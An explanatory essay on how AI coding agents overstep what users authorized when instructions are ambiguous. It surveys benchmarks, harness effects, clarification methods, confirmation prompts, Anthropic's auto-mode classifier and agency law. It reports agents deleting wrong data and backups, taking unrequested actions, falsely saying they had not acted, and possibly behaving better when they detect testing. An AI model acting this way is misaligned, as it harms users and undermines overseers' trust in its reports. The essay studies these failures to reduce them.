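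Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, ran every task in three harnesses. The agent took at least one of the unauthorized actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. This rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and harness. Overall, it was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Runs that completed the task were about as likely as runs overall to contain an unauthorized action (19.1%).

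The researchers overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorized in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and put some pressure to overstep into each one, so the rate describes difficult situations rather than ordinary work. But they counted only the actions on their list, so the rate would miss any other overstepping.

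In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). AI developers have worked hard to defend against planted instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

*SNARE* (2026) found that 19.51% of harmless coding tasks led to actions nobody had requested. It is a separate study with different tasks, and the closeness of this figure to 19.2% is a coincidence.

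### Whether the model or the harness is at fault

UnderSpecBench tested Codex-5.1-mini in two harnesses, using the same tasks and wordings. The model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its developer's own harness, and in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. If an agent guesses where it might have asked, the fault may therefore lie in the software around the model, which can come from a different company.

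Ji and colleagues conjecture that the Codex harness gives the model a built-in tool for asking the user questions, while in OpenCode the model has to stop and ask on its own initiative. They did not test this by adding or removing such a tool, and harnesses also differ in other ways, such as the standing instructions they send to the model.

The extra questions barely changed how often the model overstepped. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 32.6% of all runs in the Codex harness and 32.2% in OpenCode. Safe success was lower in Codex, at 15.5% compared with 25.3% in OpenCode, and fewer runs ended in a deferral. These totals suggest that the questions mostly replaced correct actions and silent stops, rather than wrong actions. So an investigator can't assume that the model would have asked before this particular deletion in a harness where it asks more questions.

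The model also affects how often an agent asks. In the same OpenCode harness, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. *AM-Bench* found that rates varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of one harness, NullClaw. With the same five models, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with weakened instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

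*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference between harnesses. The study gave agents 500 harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that holds some trash and also the only copy of a set of live passwords. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of its runs in OpenHands, 5.4% in Codex, 10.4% in Gemini CLI and 27.7% in Claude Code. The paper attributes the gap to permission policy, since OpenHands asks before it continues and the other three allow more by default. Averaged over models, agents also completed more tasks in OpenHands (74.8%) than in Claude Code (69.9%).

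These rates are somewhat rough. The OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the checking program had flagged were fine. All of these were in one type of task. Errors of that size can't explain a gap between 1.1% and 27.7%.

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller differences between harnesses. Their three harnesses averaged between 18.1% and 19.7%, although GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 13.5% in OpenAI's harness to 18.9% in Anthropic's. Every agent in their setup could reach a simulated user. If harnesses differ because some lack an easy way to ask, giving all of them one would narrow the gap. The smaller differences therefore fit the conjecture about Codex-5.1-mini but don't prove it.

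Their data also show that agents overstepped their bounds less often when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents decided when to ask, and they may have asked mostly where the boundary was easy to see. The simulated user also always replied and refused every proposal that went too far, which a busy person may not do.

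The user's wording and the harness can affect the same run. Qu and colleagues removed only the paragraph of the request that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. Across 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, and GLM-4.6's rose from zero to 17.1%. When the researchers varied four other features at the same time in the larger set, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits helps, but how much depends heavily on the situation.

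### Testing for needless questions

An agent that asked about everything would never guess wrong, but few people would keep using it. A fair test therefore has to penalize needless caution too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other, for instance because the request leaves out a necessary fact. An agent passes only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always holds back scores zero. An agent that chose at random could not score above 25%.

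The best of the 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action but held back on only 65.4% of those that called for restraint, while Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Not all of Opus's failures to act were needless questions, because an agent can also fail by being unable to do the task. Across all the models, the averages were 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for holding back, so the more common error was acting when they should have stopped.

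Pairs in which the requested action was ambiguous were especially hard. The best score on them was 53.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3%, compared with its 69.4% on pairs with a missing detail. This matches the pattern in *AM-Bench*, where agents asked more readily about missing details than about phrases with two meanings.

In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then said it hadn't. Several models canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Such an agent would look careful in a log of its questions, which is another reason to check what changed in the system.

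*AM-Bench* measures needless asking more directly for one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. When the instructions were complete, one run in 141 stopped with a question and left the task unfinished, compared with 39% of runs when the goal was missing. At least for this pairing, a maker could encourage more questions about unclear goals before needless ones became a serious nuisance.

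### Newer models

These studies all tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and for newer models the best figures come from the developers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, the company reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions or deleting data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Tenten, a site for software developers, gives figures from OpenAI's test of agents that operate a computer:

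| | Without Auto-Review | With Auto-Review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The percentages are rates of unintended behavior, and Auto-Review is a safeguard outside the model. Replacing the model removed about nine-tenths of the failures, and adding Auto-Review to the old model removed about four-fifths. A deployer that still had to use Sol could therefore have prevented most of these failures by adding Auto-Review.

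Anthropic's tests show a similar improvement, but the rates vary so much between tests that quoting only one can mislead. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model had a 0.8% failure rate in a test of destructive actions on live systems, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, researchers replayed coding sessions with the start of the model's output already filled in. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25% of these cases, and Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%.

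Neither company's figures isolate ambiguous instructions, so they can't replace a test like UnderSpecBench. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, but a needless refusal is a different fault from a needless question. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also noted that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which could make them look more careful than they are in use.

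### What a rate can show about one accident

A published failure rate is good evidence of whether a maker should have foreseen an error. The UnderSpecBench results have been public since July 2026, so makers of coding agents can hardly claim now that they could not have foreseen a wrong guess about a vague target.

The rates can also help estimate what caused an accident. When the target was uniquely named, agents in UnderSpecBench acted on the wrong object in about 7% of all runs (70.9% × 9.6%). With the vaguest target, they did so in about 45% (59.5% × 75.1%). The difference is 38 points, so an exact name would have prevented the error in at least 38/45, or roughly 85%, of the wrong-target runs with vague wording.

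One accident can depend on both the wording of the instruction and the harness, so the 85% figure does not measure the user's share of the blame. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 in the study by Qu and colleagues gives (27.7 − 1.1)/27.7, so about 96% of its oversteps in Claude Code would not have happened in OpenHands. The two figures come from different tests and should not be combined, but even within a single test such percentages can add up to more than 100, because the same accident can count toward both.

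A benchmark rate may also not apply to the accident, because the product may have used another model, other settings or a project in which one branch was obviously the old one. The closest evidence is a replay, in which the investigator restores a copy of the project as it was before the accident, gives the same agent the same conversation and request, and records what it does. The investigator then changes one thing at a time, such as the branch's name in the request, the harness or its confirmation setting.

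One replay is not enough, because the same agent can respond to the same request differently each time. In *AM-Bench*, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three tries on 36.1% of the weakened tasks, but in all three tries on only 9.7%. Averages over many tasks are steadier. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a test with 648 cases in which overstepping is useful but unnecessary, found that each model's overall overstepping rate barely changed between repeated runs. But if 30 replays of a single request produce no wrong deletion, the true rate of wrong deletions could still be as high as 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

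A replay also needs the same version of the model and the harness. If the developer has withdrawn that model, the investigator has to rely on the logs and on published rates for similar systems.

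## Judging whether a better design was available

A replay may show that the agent would not have deleted the colleague's branch if the harness had paused first. The missing pause was a cause of the loss, but not necessarily a design fault. The investigator still has to find out whether a reasonable maker could have added it, how much it would have burdened the product's other users, and whether some other control would have worked better.

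Device makers prefer safe design to protective measures, and protective measures to safety information. The same order of preference suits AI agents, although several parties share the power to apply the controls.

| Level | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Deleted items stay recoverable for a set period | Deployer, in the harness; user, through backups |
| Safe design | The agent can change only what the task requires | Deployer; user, when choosing what to connect |
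| Protective measure | The agent asks which object the user means | Developer, by training the model; deployer, by giving it an easy way to ask |
| Protective measure | A preview lists the changes and the user confirms them | Deployer builds it; user has to read it |
| Protective measure | A second program checks each action and blocks risky ones | Developer or deployer |
| Information for safety | Warnings, and advice on wording requests | Developer and deployer write it; user has to remember it |

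Whoever writes the harness has the most options for a better design. Anthropic writes the harness for Claude Code and also makes the model. In other products, a separate company writes the harness and can add a recoverable trash folder without changing the model.

### Making a wrong guess cheap

Suppose the harness responds to "delete the old branch" by hiding the branch from the list and erasing it 30 days later. The programmer sees the result they asked for, and the colleague has a month to notice. This control also works if the programmer pastes the wrong name or is mistaken about the project, because nobody has to spot the error when it happens.

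The recoverable copy has to be stored where the agent cannot erase it. Ji and colleagues note that the PocketOS agent deleted the backups too. A backup that can be erased with the same password protects against a failed disk, but not against an agent that has the password.

A harness can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, but it can hold them for a few minutes first. Users also sometimes need a deletion to be final, as when a customer asks a company to erase their data. For these cases, a product can offer permanent erasure as a separate command that takes more effort to give.

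Narrow permissions limit how far a wrong action can spread. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it.

Permissions help keep an agent from acting on the wrong target only if the maker chooses the right restriction. An agent confined to one project can still delete the wrong branch in it, but one that can delete only branches its own user created could not have deleted the colleague's work.

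Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem for a *sandbox*, an isolated area where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An investigator who thinks the agent had too much access should therefore check whether the user could have done the job with less access.

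### A rule for when to ask

Suppose the most likely reading of a request is right with probability *p*. Acting on that reading when it is wrong causes a loss *L*. Asking the user to clarify causes a loss *c*, which covers the user's time and the delay.

If the agent acts at once, it guesses wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the cost is *c* whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent should therefore ask when

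(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

If the agent has a 95% chance of guessing correctly (*p* = 0.95) and asking costs $1 (*c* = $1), it should ask when a wrong guess would cost more than $20. If a wrong deletion would destroy $10,000 worth of work, the expected loss from guessing is 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess would put a heading in a font that costs $5 to fix, the expected loss is $0.25, so the agent should go ahead.

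The rule also sets a minimum level of confidence. The agent should ask unless *p* is at least 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 80% for the $5 mistake and 99.99% for the $10,000 mistake. Few readings of an everyday sentence deserve 99.99% confidence, so for drastic actions a maker does not need to estimate *p* precisely and can have the agent ask whenever two objects fit the request.

Making deletion recoverable lowers *L*. If restoring the branch takes $5 of somebody's time, *L* falls from $10,000 to $5, and the question is no longer worth asking. This is a good reason to look for a safer design before adding questions.

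The rule assumes that *p* is *well calibrated*, meaning that readings the agent rates at 95% are right about 95% of the time. An overconfident agent asks too rarely. If it reports 95% but is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss on the $5 mistake is really $2, and it should have asked. In UnderSpecBench, about 75% of the actions agents took under the vaguest wording hit a wrong object. With *p* at about 0.25, even a $5 mistake has an expected loss of $3.75.

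It also assumes that the user's answer resolves the ambiguity. A reply like "the old one" does not, but the question still costs a dollar. If the answer prevents the error only a fraction *r* of the time, the benefit of asking falls to *r*(1 − *p*)*L*. A question that lists both branches with their authors and dates has a much higher *r* than "Are you sure?"

The loss has to include harm to other people, such as the colleague. The agent usually can't measure that harm, but the deployer can sort actions in advance by whether they are easy to undo. The delay caused by a question also varies, from a few seconds if the user is watching to a whole night if the agent stops at 2 a.m. and waits. When the wait would be long, the agent can finish the rest of the job and leave the deletion for the morning.

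### Estimating the chance of a wrong guess

No agent can measure *p* directly, and a model's stated confidence combines two kinds of uncertainty. The model may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model rate, before each action, how much the request leaves open, from 0 (one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing). If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask for clarification. It then separately rates its confidence in the action itself.

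Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details, such as the color of an item to buy, from half of them. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of vague tasks on which it asked. An agent that asks exactly when it should scores 1.

| What the model reports | Shopping, average F1 | Household, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
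| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, which the model can look back on at later steps | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The averages cover five models whose results differed widely. GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 on the shopping tasks, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.15. GPT-5.1 asked questions on only about a tenth of the vague shopping requests, and nearly three-quarters of its questions concerned requests that were already complete. Half the tasks were vague, so if it had asked at random, only about half of its questions would have concerned complete requests.

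The models' confidence was also too high. For GPT-5.1, the gap between stated confidence and actual success averaged between 0.24 and 0.66, depending on the method and task set. These scores measure confidence in the action, not in the reading of the request, but they are a reason not to put a model's stated confidence straight into the rule. Task success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two, which Matsnev attributes to models reasoning about whether the request was vague instead of about the task.

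Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, work on the other assumption, that the answer will help. They trained a small separate model to write the questions and rewarded it for how much each exchange raised the probability of the user's true goal. If *G* is that goal, written out in *n* tokens (words or parts of words), *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the answer, the reward is

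(1/*n*) [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)].

Suppose the model gives the right branch a 50% chance before a question and 99% after the answer. Before dividing by *n*, the reward is log(0.99/0.50), or about 0.68. Asking "Are you sure?" leaves the chance at 50%, so the reward is zero, the same as for staying silent. A question that only adds confusing material has a negative reward.

The researchers tested the training on simulated customer-service work for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell to 23.0%. So the choice of questions mattered more than their number.

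This method would need a change before it could protect the branch. The question-writing model uses the result of an action to determine whether to generate a question, which works after a failed search but is too late after a deletion. Its training also requires the user's true goal, which real users seldom write down.

She and colleagues avoid estimating a probability. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, checks whether each proposed action traces back to something the user said or the agent found. It has three stages, and language models make the judgments:

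1. Does the chosen tool fit the task?
2. Does each detail, such as an amount or a recipient, come from the request or from earlier results?
3. Do the request and its context support only one action?

In the third and last stage, the checking model is not shown the agent's proposed action, so it can't just produce a justification for it. A request to delete "the old branch" would pass the first two stages, because deletion is the right tool and the branch's name comes from the project's own list. It should fail the third, because another branch fits the description just as well.

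| Share of runs | Single-question check | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions missed, mostly vague requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong actions missed, mixed office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Interruptions when the agent had done the task correctly (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Needless interruptions (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |

The single-question check consists of asking a language model whether an action is misaligned. ProvenanceGuard was far better at catching guesses about vague requests, which is the relevant case here. On the office tasks, it did no better than the single-question check when GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran both. The increase in needless interruptions was not statistically significant, but She and colleagues acknowledge that 34 runs are too few to rule out an increase. ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan, so a mistake in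 the plan can get through, and it does not check free text such as the body of an email.

With a fast model, ProvenanceGuard took 2.9 seconds and cost about $0.011 per task. That cost is tiny compared with an expected loss of $500. However, it blocks any action that has a rival reading, even when little is at stake. A maker could combine it with the rule above by running the third stage only before actions that are hard to undo.

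Matsnev's paper is from June 2026, and She et al. presented theirs in October, so the maker of an agent that deleted a branch in April could not have copied either. But without any new research, the maker could have had the agent list the branches that matched the request and ask the user to pick one.

### What a confirmation prompt prevents

Many agents use a simpler protection, in which the harness shows the proposed command and waits for the user to approve it. If the user reads this approval prompt and notices the error with probability *a*, the prompt prevents only *a*(1 − *p*)*L* of the expected loss. In the $10,000 example, the prompt is worth $500 if the user always notices the error and nothing if the user never reads it.

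Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and links this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. But a high approval rate is not enough to show inattention. If 2% of an agent's proposals are bad, a perfectly attentive user approves 98% of them, only two percentage points fewer than someone who approves everything without reading. Most commands a coding agent proposes are routine, so 93% may be about the right share to approve. Measuring attention requires counting how many of the bad proposals users reject.

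In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

These rates give a rough idea of *a*. The table keeps *p* at 0.95 and the cost of a prompt at $1.

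| User | *a* | Expected loss prevented when *L* = $10,000 | Smallest *L* that justifies the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always notices | 1 | $500 | $20 |
| Tester early in a session | 0.17 | $85 | $118 |
| Average tester | 0.136 | $68 | $147 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | $25 | $400 |

If repetition wore the testers down, each needless prompt makes the important ones less effective. But sessions with many prompts are also longer, so ordinary tiredness may explain part of the drop.

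The study has other weaknesses as evidence about real users. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces the prompts. Still, the dangerous command in the study was meant to be obvious. Users may catch a prompt to delete the wrong branch even less often, because it looks just like a prompt to delete the right one unless it shows whose branch it is.

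Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the difference can't be attributed to attention alone. Still, it suggests that users give more thought to a single plan for the whole job, written in ordinary language, than to each of a long series of shell commands.

### Replacing the prompt with an automatic check

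The product Anthropic was promoting, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. A second model, the *classifier*, reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

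Ambiguous requests do cause trouble in practice, though the incidents rarely make the news. Anthropic designed the classifier partly around incidents in its own log, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. In an example adapted from the log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names and tries to delete them. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which could belong to someone else.

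Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that the testers saw (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through, so adding their judgment to auto mode would have raised the total to 943.

These commands were plainly dangerous, and an automatic check such as a classifier can detect that a deletion is risky and that the request doesn't clearly cover it. The programmer still has to say which branch to delete, because only they know which one they had in mind.

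An early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes a programmer submits for review) does not authorize the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

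### When a careless click is the user's fault

A user who approves a deletion without reading the prompt has made a use error. To find out whether the design was also at fault, the investigator needs to see the prompt as it appeared and count the prompts that came before it.

A user who approves a long shell command with a branch name in the middle, at the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, has done what most people would do. In Anthropic's study, 86% of testers approved a command that should have alarmed them, and a maker can't treat something that common as a personal failing. A better prompt would be the first that week, give the branch's name, say that a colleague last changed it in April and that nobody has merged the work, and require the user to type the name to continue. A user who gets past that prompt has had a real chance to prevent the loss and bears much of the responsibility.

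Before release, makers can measure how many people read a confirmation prompt by inserting a harmless fake into a test session, as Anthropic did. A company that relies on the prompt as its only protection should know this number. If it never checked, it has little basis for saying the prompt was adequate.

The same reasoning applies to users who turn prompts off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python command, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Users make these choices deliberately, but the choices count as abnormal use only if the maker had no other reasonable control available. Auto mode is one such control, because while it is on it ignores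 the very broad rules and keeps the narrow ones.

### Repeating the order back

Aviation and medicine have long used a stronger kind of confirmation for spoken orders. The person who receives the order repeats it, and the person who gave it listens for mistakes. Pilots read back altitudes and headings to air traffic controllers. In American hospitals, staff write down a telephone order and read it back to the doctor.

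The rule for deciding when to ask also applies to reading an order back. Suppose listeners mishear one spoken order in 30, and a read-back costs the equivalent of $1 and always exposes the error. Reading the order back is then worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $30.

Read-back also depends on the listener noticing mistakes. A controller who expects to hear the right altitude may hear it even when the pilot says a different one, and the error then goes uncorrected.

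When a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch", the agent has to state its own interpretation, giving the branch's full name and a detail or two that would look wrong if it had picked the wrong one. Replying "Deleting the old branch" gains nothing, because it is as ambiguous as the request. Repeating an altitude word for word is enough to catch a mishearing, because an altitude is short and has one meaning. The main risk with an agent is that it understands every word correctly but picks the wrong object.

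An ordinary permission prompt may show the user something like a shell command, which describes what the computer will do, and the user has to translate that back into what they wanted. A good read-back is already written in those terms, so the user can compare it directly with what they meant. A study like Anthropic's could test whether this raises *a* for agents by showing the two versions to different groups.

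### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish the standards they want their models to follow, and an investigator can use these as evidence of what each company considered reasonable.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, includes an example in which an assistant misunderstands a request to "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files. To avoid this, the Model Spec says the assistant should identify where its choice of action depends on a guess about what the user wants, and check with the user "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

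Together, this advice resembles a rule to guess freely where a mistake is harmless and ask where it isn't. But "as appropriate" sets no threshold, so almost any single decision could comply. The advice was also a fairly weak default in the earlier February 2025 edition. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among that edition's guidelines, the level that other instructions can most easily override, so a deployer that wanted fewer interruptions could change it.

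Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but that clear rules make the most sense when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. Under the constitution, Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when it is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, though a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

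Anthropic's reasoning about rules supports a fixed control for deletions, because irreversible loss is a serious error and a control in the harness is more predictable than a model's judgment. Auto mode partly follows this approach. Its classifier is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

These documents describe intended behavior. If an agent guesses instead of asking before an irreversible deletion, the developer can't easily argue that asking would have been unreasonable, because its own published guidance was to ask. A court might treat the documents differently, depending on the legal test for an alternative design.

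### Whether constant questions make agents useless

People use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the product asks before every file change and shell command. Too many questions also make a product less safe if they lead users to switch the checks off. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because the prompts were leading its engineers to do this.

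The rule for asking avoids most of these interruptions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and interprets its instructions correctly 95% of the time. A mistake would cost $5 on 197 of those actions and $10,000 on the other three.

| Policy | Cost of questions | Expected loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $1,549.25 | $1,549.25 |
| Always ask | $200 | $0 | $200 |
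| Ask about the three costly actions | $3 | $49.25 | $52.25 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a few actions carry most of the risk. The table also makes the policy of always asking look better than it is, because the numbers are set as if the user would answer the two-hundredth question as carefully as the first.

Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask per task. The success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then leveled off or declined. They suggest that too many exchanges fill the agent's working memory with distracting material. Asking at the right moments can also save time, because the agent doesn't pursue a wrong approach first. With one of their five agents, the total number of steps fell from 24 to 19.5.

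Automatic checks can reduce the interruptions further. The early version of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about two in a run of 500 actions. Each wrong block usually results in a retry rather than an interruption, because the agent tries another approach before asking the user. The harness escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

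The objection is strongest for jobs made up of many small, irreversible actions, such as sending 400 individual emails to customers. Asking the user about each one would defeat the purpose, and there may be no single step consequential enough to ask about. The deployer can show the user the list of recipients and a few sample messages, then send a small first batch and hold the rest for an hour. If the agent has misread the request, the first complaints arrive before most of the emails have been sent.

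## Dividing the loss between user, deployer and developer

The device procedure can show that a harness should have paused before deleting the colleague's branch, but it can't show who should pay for the lost work. A court can hold a careless user liable even if the design was also poor.

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to get the sedative Versed from a computerized drug cabinet. She typed "VE", but the cabinet listed drugs by generic name, and Versed's is midazolam. She overrode the cabinet's restrictions, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. The patient died. A search that accepts two letters makes this mistake more likely, and cabinet makers have since offered a setting that requires five. But Vaught had also missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and in 2022 a jury convicted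 her of criminally negligent homicide. The hospital, which had deployed the cabinet, had already paid the patient's family a settlement.

### Orders to human agents

Courts divided losses from unclear orders long before software existed. In law, the person who gives the order is the *principal*, and a human agent carries it out on the principal's behalf.

In *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant named Livingston wrote to a firm in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar within a price limit, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm could get only about 400 tons at his price, and shipped that. Livingston refused the sugar because he had meant a single cargo of roughly 500 tons, while the firm had read the letter as allowing smaller shipments. The lower courts disagreed about what the letter meant. The House of Lords, then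 Britain's highest court, ruled for the firm. Under that ruling, if an order has two possible meanings and the human agent adopts one of them in good faith, the principal cannot disown the result by saying they meant the other.

The Supreme Court of Louisiana called this a settled rule in 1851, and a New York court restated it in *Kinnear v. Powell* in 1893, citing the sugar case. In an early US federal decision, Federal Cases' *Case No. 7,822*, the court reasoned that ambiguous orders should be read against the principal who gave them, because the principal chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones.

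The federal decision gives no such protection to a human agent who has received a clear order. Such an agent must follow the order strictly or refuse to act. In most of the well-known AI incidents, the AI agent disobeyed a clear order, so a human agent in its place would probably have been liable for the loss.

A principal who gives a clear order by mistake bears the loss. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer into ordering large transfers. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank's duty to make inquiries did not apply, because the customer had unequivocally told it to pay. By analogy, a programmer who asks a human assistant to delete a branch, but pastes in the full name of the wrong one, would have little basis for blaming the assistant.

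The English Court of Appeal described a limit on the protection for good-faith guesses in *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers had ordered cloves from Singapore and paid by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller. They then heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and got an Indian court to block the payment. By then a second bank had already paid the seller, and the issuing bank refused to reimburse it. Lord Justice Robert Goff, speaking for the court, said that anyone who relies on their own reading of an ambiguous instruction must have acted reasonably. If the ambiguity is plain from the document and there is time, they may have to ask what the principal meant, especially since modern communications make asking easy. The second bank won on a different ground, which was that the issuing bank had clearly told it that it was entitled to act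 and would be reimbursed.

American law takes much the same approach. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes court-made law in its *Restatements*. Section 2.02 of its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Open Casebook reproduces, gives a human agent authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, as the human agent "reasonably understands" them. If the human agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the same position would take it to mean in context, including anything the human agent had notice of. A human assistant who had just spent ten minutes discussing one branch with the programmer could not reasonably delete another.

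### Why the rule fits AI only in part

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between persons in which one agrees to act for the other. An AI model can't agree to anything in this sense, owns no money, and can't be sued. The Institute's official comments classify a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

Companies have had little success arguing that they are not responsible for what their chatbots say. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

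In the sugar case, the rule chose between two parties who could both pay. If applied mechanically to AI, it would protect a model that has nothing to lose and leave the user with the whole loss. Applying the rule to AI therefore requires deciding who takes the place of the Mauritius firm. The company that writes the harness is the best candidate, because it charges a fee and decides when the product stops to ask the user for clarification. The case for the developer is similar if the problem comes from how the model interprets requests.

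These companies deserve less protection than the Mauritius firm did. The firm had to interpret one letter, and a reply from Liverpool would have taken weeks. An AI company decides in advance how its product will handle millions of requests, and it can test the results. Its product can also prompt the user for clarification within a second. So Goff's condition would apply to most unclear requests for an irreversible action, at least while the user is at the keyboard.

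An agent told to "delete the old branch" must first find the branch, and the list it retrieves will show two candidates. In the *Restatement*'s terms, it then has notice of the ambiguity, even though the instruction looks complete. A human assistant who saw that list and picked a branch without asking could not safely rely on the sugar case.

### Errors made with someone else's automated system

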